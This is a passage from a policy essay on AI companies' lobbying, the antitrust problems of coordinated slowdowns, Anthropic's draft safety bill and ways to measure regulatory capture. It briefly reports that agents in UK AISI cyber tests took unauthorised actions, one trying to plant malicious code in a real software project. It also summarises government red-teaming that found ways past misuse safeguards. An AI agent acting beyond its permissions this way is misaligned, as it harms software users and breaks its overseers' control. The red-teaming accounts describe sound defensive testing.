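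The plan fits the entry-barrier argument poorly. Its duties fall on the few leading companies, including Anthropic, and Anthropic had to give something up in the first step before any rival had to follow. A better commercial explanation is that Anthropic was ahead and wanted to stay there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself.

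Amodei's own essay gives this reading some support. It says that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that preserves everyone's commercial position is worth most to the leading company, although Amodei presumably meant to reassure people that caution need not be ruinous.

The distraction argument holds up somewhat better. The three steps are about testing and the speed of development, so they do little about Shoker's example of military AI. The Associated Press also pointed out that the warnings let both companies present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. But one of Amodei's two reasons was a hacking incident that had already happened at another company, so it is hard to accuse him of using a hypothetical danger to hide it.

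In response, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because it costs money, although the company chooses when to end it.

Washington did not impose binding rules on the companies, whether or not they wanted them. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and at the end of September he held a signing ceremony for a voluntary accord. Yew and Judge describe this kind of outcome, but the president's dislike of regulation explains it at least as well as the companies' influence does.

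### Permission to slow down together

The second step of Amodei's plan could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because doing so raises prices and leaves customers with less. If four leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

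The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration made the entry-barrier argument when it called the request "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking an exemption from existing law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the left-leaning Washington Monthly.

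An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would help everyone outside it catch up, so "moat" is probably the wrong word for it. It would protect the leaders from newcomers only if the government imposed the same limits on the rest of the industry. The more serious worry is collusion. Companies in a race have to spend heavily on computing power and researchers just to keep their place. If they all slow down together, each can save money without falling behind the others, while customers wait longer for better products.

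A private lawsuit made roughly this complaint in September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of already coordinating a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The case also shows why a company that sincerely wanted to coordinate would ask for legal protection first. A company might want an exemption now because it expects Congress to take years to pass a safety law, so Ferguson's two requests are compatible.

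The idea of an antitrust exemption was older than the September warnings. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one stage secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). A critic could say that the warnings later helped win support for something the industry already wanted. But people who took the risks seriously may equally have seen the legal problem early.

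The charge of collusion depends largely on how wide the exemption would be. Companies can tell each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, or share methods for testing them, without agreeing on when to release anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can already accommodate safety cooperation or whether regulators should issue clearer guidance. Either would give the companies much less than a broad exemption. If they rejected a narrow arrangement under government supervision and held out for a broad one, the charge would be much stronger.

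### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report such a risk. Companies could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result.

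The main rival was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about AI's dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's version was even weaker. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's let evaluators certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

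The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noted that the judge would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

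Both bills would override state laws on advanced AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the system. Hashim did find some parts of Anthropic's bill better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on what to do when a model escapes containment.

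A company trying to price out small rivals would have wanted expensive, licensed audits, but Bullock complained that the bill's audits would be too cheap. The bill also doesn't fit the distraction argument especially well. Although its federal powers cover only catastrophes, it explicitly leaves child-safety laws and some other state laws in place.

Yew and Judge's account comes much closer. The draft would have made testing compulsory but given government no say in what counts as a good test. Evaluators would have depended on fees from the companies they examined, much like the credit-rating agencies in the paper. But some of the angriest critics of Anthropic's bill were people who want strict rules against catastrophe, so it is a mistake to treat everyone who warns of catastrophe as part of one commercial campaign.

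Fear of the government may have mattered more than any of this. In June, the Commerce Department's use of export controls had taken Anthropic's newest models offline. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. A company in that position has an obvious reason to want a judge to review the department's decisions. The motive is self-interested, but an official with unchecked power to withdraw a product could also abuse that power.

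Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were too new to have been written into legislative language. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill says, and that legislators may treat the bill as the starting point for a compromise.

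In November Amodei published an outline for tougher legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies could let AI improve itself. Such limits would restrict the leading companies most, and proposing them is a large shift from his 2024 warning against legislating "too early". By November Anthropic had also started working with embedded evaluators. On paper, this is the change of position one would hope to see if the objection about immature science had been sincere. But the September essay was also much tougher than the bill Anthropic was circulating at about the same time, so the text it next gives to Congress will be better evidence than the outline.

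## The view that companies supply knowledge governments need

Anthropic said it wrote its draft bill because policymakers had asked for one. Defenders of policy teams think officials are right to ask. A company that builds an AI model knows what data went into it, how it performed in internal tests and what its successor can do. Officials who write rules without that knowledge may demand something impossible or fail to address the danger they had in mind.

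Legislators who want companies to test every new model before release may need to know which products share a model. In September 2026, Anthropic had two products that did, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Fable was generally available, while Mythos let vetted researchers do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable blocked. A legislator who didn't know this might write a law that made the company run the same tests twice, or one that let it test only the more restricted product and release both.

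OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that capable models become riskier if governments lack the information they need to respond. Companies have supplied some of this information on request. In 2023 the British government asked about nine areas of safety practice, and Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) covered, for example, how the company tested its models and protected their trained parameters from theft.

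American agencies use what outsiders tell them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules of every kind and estimated that about 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. When a comment matched a provision that the agency later changed, the agency directly adopted the comment's wording in about 11% of cases, compared with 26% for provisions that the agency added. These numbers cover all commenters and all subjects, so they don't measure how useful AI companies are. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that business comments on AI cite less evidence than other comments of the same length, although a company's most useful knowledge may be unpublished and therefore hard to cite.

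### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying worked by persuasion, or by trading donations for votes, we would expect them to concentrate on undecided legislators instead. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a gift of labour and information. Legislators care about many issues but have too few staff to work on all of them. A lobbyist who knows one issue well can supply policy analysis, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes, which helps the legislator make progress on a goal they already share.

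Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it a finished speech, which saves ten hours. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and, if its priorities stay the same, spends 22 of them on AI. Two of the ten saved hours go to AI and eight go to other issues. A lobbyist would therefore rather give help that the office can use only by working on AI, such as an offer to develop an amendment with one of its staff. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which the donor's contribution grows with the recipient's own. Each hour the office spends on AI now achieves more, so the office has a reason to move staff onto AI and may neglect other issues.

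The theory is about elected legislators, who can choose their causes more freely than civil servants can. But a ministry that wants to finish a testing standard by June may be just as short of staff, and a company engineer who spends a week explaining the tests subsidises the ministry's work in much the same way.

On this account, a lobbyist has little reason to lie, because the allied legislator wants the same outcome. Hall and Deardorff add that lying can ruin a lobbyist's career in Congress. Legislators can truthfully say that lobbyists help them do their jobs. But groups with more money can give more help. Officials who favour strict audits and officials who favour light ones both need technical support, but a company will lend its engineers to the ones it agrees with. Public interest groups can help their own allies, and often have a better reputation for accuracy, but business does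 far more of the lobbying. Policy can therefore tilt toward business even if every fact the lobbyists supply is true.

### When a biased expert is worth hearing

Companies also advise officials who don't share their aims, and those officials have to decide how much to believe. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a biased expert can credibly say. In their model, each side knows what the other wants, but the expert knows something the decision-maker doesn't and sends a message about it. The expert can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it, so economists call it "cheap talk".

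In a simple model, an official must decide how lenient a testing rule should be, from 0 (very strict) to 1 (very lenient). The best rule for the public depends on how dangerous the models are, which only the firm knows. To the official, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be the best one. The firm always wants the rule to be 0.1 more lenient than the best value. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. Without advice, the official should choose 0.5, and the official's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

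The firm can't simply report the right value, because if the official believed its reports, a firm that knew the answer was 0.4 would say 0.5 and get what it wanted. The official would expect this and subtract 0.1, the firm would respond by adding 0.2, and eventually the official could learn nothing from the firm's exact numbers.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the firm says only whether the best rule is below or above 0.3. The official then chooses the middle of the range indicated, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the best rule is 0.3, the firm wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so it gains nothing by lying. If the best rule is 0.2, the firm wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "below". If the best rule is 0.35, the firm wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above".

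No other dividing line works. With a line at 0.5, the official would choose 0.25 or 0.75. A firm that knew the answer was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely say "above". Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course, derives the general condition that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the firm's bias. Here that difference is 0.4, so the two ranges have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. A third range would not fit, because even if the lowest had almost no length, the other two would need lengths of at least 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the full scale of 1.

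An official who picks the middle of a range of length *L* has an expected squared error of *L*²/12. The answer falls in the lower range 30% of the time and in the upper range 70%, so the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. That is more than 60% lower than without advice, even though the adviser is biased and the official knows it.

"Below 0.3" also narrows the possibilities much more than "above 0.3" does, because a firm that wants leniency seldom gains by asking for strictness. Outside the model, an official can likewise usually learn more from a company's admission that its product is dangerous than from its assurance that the product is safe, unless the company profits from the warning.

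A firm whose aims are further from the public's can credibly say less:

| How much more lenient the firm wants the rule | What it can credibly say | Official's expected squared error after hearing it | Squared error if the firm sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact answer | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges, divided at 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
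| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.25 the dividing line reaches 0, so the official may as well ignore the firm.

The last column is a problem for critics of self-regulation. If a firm with a bias of 0.1 set the rule itself, the rule would always be 0.1 too lenient, a squared error of only 0.01. The official would do better to let this firm decide than to ask its advice, because the firm would then use everything it knows instead of hiding some of it. But at a bias of 0.3, letting the firm decide is worse than not consulting it at all.

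The model also depends on the official knowing which way the firm is biased and by how much. Critics disagree about whether AI companies want strict rules that hurt rivals or loose rules that constrain them little, and an official who can't tell which will struggle to correct for the bias. The bias may also be large, because a company could earn billions from a lenient rule while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

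A biased expert may be more believable about comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it is, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Honest advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. A company that dislikes all testing might likewise say truthfully which of two proposed tests would reveal more. But one test will usually be cheaper for the company, which gives it a reason to recommend that one.

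### Evidence that officials can check

Companies often have documents to back up what they say. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to models, introduced by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which an expert can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Most companies are in between, since they can distort the truth but risk penalties or damage to their reputation if someone finds out.

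A company with hard evidence can face pressure to reveal it even when disclosure is voluntary. Suppose a firm has a test result that proves what the best rule is, and the official knows the firm has it. If the result supports a very lenient rule, the firm will disclose it. The official therefore infers that a silent firm has a less favourable result, and plans a stricter rule for it. This gives firms with the next most favourable results a reason to disclose too, and the official then infers an even worse result from silence. Eventually only a firm with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the official learns the result whether or not the firm reveals it.

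Officials can't reliably interpret a company's silence about a test result if they aren't sure that the result exists. AI companies run many internal tests, and outsiders don't know about all of them. If a company says nothing about whether its model can help to build a weapon, it may have had an alarming result or it may never have run the test. A rule that made companies list their tests, even without the results, would make their silence easier to interpret.

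An official can also ask someone else who knows the same facts. In a simple case Wolitzky describes, two biased experts report separately. The official acts on their reports if they agree, and otherwise does something both experts would hate. Neither expert can gain by lying while the other tells the truth, so both can be truthful.

AI companies are a poor fit for this scheme because they can't examine each other's unreleased models. They may also all prefer lighter rules, and they can agree on what to say through a trade association. Campaigners and trade unions have different interests but know much less about the models. Officials would learn more from someone, such as a tester at a safety institute, who has a company's access but not its stake in the answer.

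### What government testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described the results of giving government testers this kind of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a weakness in the AI itself to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

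The British institute, AISI, spent that summer looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the separate models that OpenAI uses to monitor for misuse. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies.

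Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. Both institutes tested early versions of the software that screens conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for misuse. Anthropic gave the testers internal documents about the safeguards, including a list of weaknesses it already knew about. The testers found several ways past the software. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and redesigned the system because of another.

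The governments confirmed the outline of the companies' accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its tests benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the work had led to concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Everyone involved had some reason to present the partnership as a success, but the accounts are specific about what went wrong, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own products.

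Much of the expertise in these cases came from the governments. Anthropic says that officials brought deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers think. The companies mainly contributed access to their systems, along with engineers who could explain and fix them.

The companies and the government testers also wanted nearly the same thing, to close holes that let criminals take over customers' computers, so in Crawford and Sobel's terms the bias was close to zero. It would be larger if they were discussing whether the law should require such tests, or who should be able to block a release that fails them. The September accounts are therefore good evidence that access helps governments find flaws, but they provide little evidence about whether officials should trust the same companies' advice on legislation.

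### Access that companies can withdraw

A year later, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites reports from later that month that AISI would not get new models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies could refuse because the testing was voluntary.

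Weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, AISI published awkward findings about its predecessor, Mythos 5. Ticong reports that agents in the institute's cyber tests took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm.

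Anthropic may have refused to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 to avoid another bad report, but there is no direct evidence of that. The model was available only to selected American organisations, which could explain the decision, although the same had been true of Mythos 5 and AISI had still tested it. The British government said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. In theory, when evidence can be checked, officials can treat a company's silence as an admission that the evidence is unfavourable. They couldn't do so here because the refusal had several plausible explanations.

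### What governments can learn for themselves

Governments can reduce their dependence on companies by hiring their own experts. AISI's team includes specialists in attacking AI systems, and the flaws the team has found suggest that public employees can do this work well. A ministry could also pay universities or independent laboratories to examine models already on the market.

OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which intends to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical specifications for assessing AI. An understaffed regulator might welcome ready-made methods. But if it used them, it would depend on an organisation that a leading AI company helped create, and Yew and Judge's worry about voluntary standards would apply.

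Governments can hire experts to replace a company's advice much more easily than they can replace access to its models and test results. A government could employ the best machine-learning researchers and still not know what a company found in its internal tests or what its next model can do. It needs the company to disclose those facts, but it doesn't need the company's opinion on which law to pass. A legal duty to hand over test results and give inspectors access to models would meet much of that need, so the argument that companies supply necessary knowledge supports compulsory disclosure at least as well as it supports lobbying.

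Companies can fairly reply that compulsion works only if officials know what to ask for. In 2025 OpenAI built special configurations of its systems in response to what AISI's testers had just found, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. A legislator could hardly have specified all that in advance, and a company under legal orders might have its lawyers hand over only the minimum. But officials who already have a right to the basic facts can ask better questions, and a company can't punish them for an unwelcome report by withholding its next model.

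## How to tell influence from agreement

A government can do what a company wants for reasons other than the company's request. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, America's new broadcasting regulator, refused to open more of the radio spectrum to stations. Scholars came to treat this as a classic case of capture, since existing broadcasters gained from having fewer competitors. But when David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record, they found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to influence the decision improperly. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* argues that broadcasters hardly needed to, because every other major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, also supported the decision.

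Critics of AI policy teams often cite weak rules that companies had asked for, or warnings about catastrophe that would help the companies that issued them, while defenders often cite useful suggestions that officials adopted. In each case, officials might have made the same decision without the companies' input.

### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* proposes a three-part standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

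The account of the public interest has to be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter suggested that a statute's intent could serve as the standard, since elected legislators passed the statute. That works well for an agency applying an existing law, but it helps much less when companies are lobbying over whether to have a law at all, as they mostly have been on AI in the United States.

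People who allege capture most often offer a motive instead of evidence of action and intent. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father days before the father was killed, the police would want to question the son, but no court would convict him on the argument alone. Showing that an industry gained from a policy isn't enough either, because nearly every policy redistributes income and so benefits someone, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out.

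Most arguments about AI companies are incomplete by this standard. People who argue that the companies want strict rules to keep out rivals usually show a motive and little else. Birhane and colleagues recorded many attempts at influence but didn't measure whether policy changed. Companies that defend their lobbying as expert advice are really disputing what the public interest is, because a rule can change in the way industry wants and also improve.

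Carpenter and Moss accept that the standard will miss some real cases. They think the case that probably comes closest to meeting it is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the American airline market until Congress abolished the board, but even there they find proof of industry's role elusive. It is reasonable for officials to take precautions against capture, such as publishing their meetings with lobbyists, on much weaker evidence than they would need to announce that it had happened.

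### Counting requests

The simplest way to measure influence is to compare what a group asked for with what the government decided. Political scientists call this preference attainment. The method can cover hundreds of decisions, and it can detect the effects of secret lobbying because the outcome is public even when the meetings aren't. But it tends to overestimate influence, according to *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008).

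Suppose a company makes 20 requests in a consultation and the final policy includes 12 of them. The company appears to have succeeded 60% of the time. However, officials had announced 8 of those 12 measures before the company wrote, much as the British government named its preferred option when it opened its 2024 consultation on AI and copyright. Of the 12 requests that officials had not already announced, they adopted 4. If comparable requests from others succeed 25% of the time, the company could have expected 3 of those 12 to succeed anyway.

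| Invented example | Requests | Adopted | Expected without special influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had already announced the measure | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Officials had not announced it | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 11 |

The company's apparent success is now only one request more than expected, which could easily be luck. If each of the 12 requests had an independent 25% chance of success, a company with no special influence would win 4 or more about 35% of the time.

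This correction can also understate influence. The company may have lobbied privately for the 8 measures before officials announced them, in which case the calculation leaves out the company's biggest success. The 25% rate may include requests from other AI companies, which would hide any influence the industry had as a whole. The one extra request might be an exemption worth more to the company than the other 19 requests together. Dür makes a similar point about a group that wins only 20% of the time but gets everything it cares about most.

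A company's written requests may not be what it really wants, since it can ask for more than it expects to get. It may also have prevented an outcome it considered worse. If campaigners push for a stricter rule and the company pushes back equally hard, the rule stays the same and neither side appears to have had any influence.

Researchers seldom know how often a group would get its way without lobbying, because they usually study only the issues on which it lobbied. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems to address this question, including some whose organisations hardly lobbied.

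Despite these problems, counting outcomes across many issues can correct assumptions drawn from a few famous cases. Dür describes an American project that asked randomly chosen lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, then followed those 98 issues. Business was only slightly more successful than other groups, and a group's money only weakly predicted its success. The amounts AI companies report spending on lobbying are therefore a poor guide to how much they have changed policy.

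### Comparing texts

Researchers can also compare lobbying papers with successive drafts of a law. Long identical passages are unlikely to be a coincidence. During negotiations on the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the British member of the European Parliament Malcolm Harbour proposed amendments with over 25% of their content copied from lobby papers, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. Hildén (2021), in *Lobby In/Policy Out*, compared the EU institutions' versions of the GDPR with position papers and found that interest groups had introduced some of the law's key concepts.

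Copied wording shows where a politician got the text, but not whether the company changed the politician's mind. A politician who already agreed with the company might copy its wording to save time, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. Parliament may also reject the copied amendment. Perhaps for these reasons, studies of copying and studies of outcomes can have different results. Marco Maas of LobbyPlag, a project that tracked copied amendments, told DW that companies had far more influence than non-governmental organisations. In a large study, the political scientist Heike Klüver found that business was not more influential.

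Klüver used software that estimates a document's political position from its words, which lets researchers compare far more papers than anyone could read closely. In *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) argued that EU lobbying papers fit the method's assumptions poorly. Klüver (2015) replied that none of their objections prevented researchers from using it. The method could give wrong estimates, at least for short texts, because "we support stricter audits" and "we oppose stricter audits" differ by only one word.

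Even a close match that a person has checked can be hard to interpret. In the same November 2025 package that would loosen the AI Act, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Data in which a code replaces someone's name would no longer count as personal for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person. DigitalEurope had asked for almost exactly this. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl present the match as a sign of Big Tech's influence.

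The Commission gave another explanation for the change, saying it took account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how faithfully the change reflects the ruling. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR* (2026) argues that the court had long taken this approach, while the EU's data protection authorities criticised the new definition. DigitalEurope and the Commission may both have been following the court. But the industry had wanted for years to make more commercial use of such data, so the ruling could also have given the Commission a convenient reason to agree.

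DigitalEurope (2026) objected that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, which also includes manufacturers, energy firms and health care companies. If so, matching its paper with the Commission's text can't show which industry wanted the change. The apparent success may also be temporary. In February 2026 a leaked draft of the member states' position deleted the new definition, so whether a researcher records a success or a failure for DigitalEurope depends on whether they stop at the Commission's proposal or the leaked draft.

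In another of the campaigners' examples, the texts don't match very well. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support letting companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse people who abused the right to make such requests. Either exception could help Google, but the German government had also lobbied for the Commission's change. Finding out whether Google had persuaded the German government would require knowing what happened inside the ministry.

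### Tracing a decision

Process tracing means reconstructing those events. Researchers try to establish what the company wanted, when it asked, which officials it met and how they responded. They use minutes, emails, interviews and documents released under freedom-of-information laws, along with leaks such as Anthropic's draft bill. This is usually the best way to find the evidence of action and intent that Carpenter's standard requires.

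Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a court document in which Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the EU's proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which would have strengthened the privacy of online communications. Google said it had worked behind the scenes with other companies. The document is direct evidence that Google tried to delay the regulation, but weaker evidence that it caused the delay, because lobbyists have good reason to exaggerate their influence.

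In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created a national railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter, which scholars have repeatedly quoted as proof of regulatory capture, shows only what one interested observer predicted.

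More often the problem is missing documents. Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because a researcher who can't find one link in the causal chain may conclude there was none. Officials sometimes soften a proposal before anyone complains, to avoid a fight with a powerful industry, so there is no email to find. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists may exaggerate their influence and officials tend to deny being influenced.

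Researchers also have to decide how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' association that stopped the EU from creating a compensation fund for oil spills. The study concluded that the association was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the association got what it wanted. Much lobbying on AI also concerns technical questions, such as how much computing power brings a model under a law, and the answers can determine whether the law applies to a company.

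Dür recommends combining methods so that one that overestimates influence can offset one that underestimates it. This is sensible, but it takes more work, and there is no rule for what to conclude if the methods disagree.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Cases in which companies lost or opposed each other are useful because the outcome differed from what at least some of them wanted. They help test the claim that AI companies have captured policy in general. If that claim were true, the companies would rarely lose on what matters most to them. These cases can't show how often the industry wins, since they are drawn from its harder fights.

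In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI also favoured having Congress take AI regulation away from the states. Other supporters of the moratorium included the trade association TechNet and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Backers complained that differing state laws would be hard to comply with.

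Carpenter and Moss had described this kind of measure as a way to weaken regulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. The largest companies, the White House and many congressional Republicans supported the moratorium, so a theory of general capture would have predicted another success. Instead, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Opponents included most Republican governors, state legislators, AI safety groups and parents whose children had died, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

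The companies had more support than the margin suggests. Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, so Ted Cruz, who had suggested the idea in May, must have voted to remove it. Negotiations over a compromise had just collapsed, and by then there was little to gain from defending the moratorium. The Senate passed the whole bill by only 51 votes to 50, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports, so Senate leaders couldn't risk losing many Republicans over AI.

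The companies may have had more influence earlier, when the moratorium got into the president's most important bill. But Cruz and the White House also wanted it there, and we can't tell from the vote who persuaded whom. Even the proposal that the Senate rejected was milder than the original, since it would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million infrastructure fund.

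### California's SB 53

Carpenter and Moss expect companies to unite more easily behind deregulation, which cuts costs for all of them, than behind a rule that helps some and hurts others. This fits what happened two months later, when AI companies split over California's SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a law on the most advanced models.

Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill, although it said it would have preferred federal rules. Meta and OpenAI spoke positively of the law but had not championed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, two trade associations with some of these companies as members, asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. He signed it on 29 September 2025. If the industry had captured the process in general, we would have expected him to veto it, as he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024,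 or at least the law to be one the trade associations could accept.

By then the bill was much weaker. The original version required independent audits from 2030 (Transformer, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*), but the final version did not. Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

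The bill's opponents did well compared with the earlier draft but badly compared with having no law, so whether they won depends on the baseline. The choice of baseline matters in other cases too. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of a group's success change when researchers account for what would have happened without a new decision.

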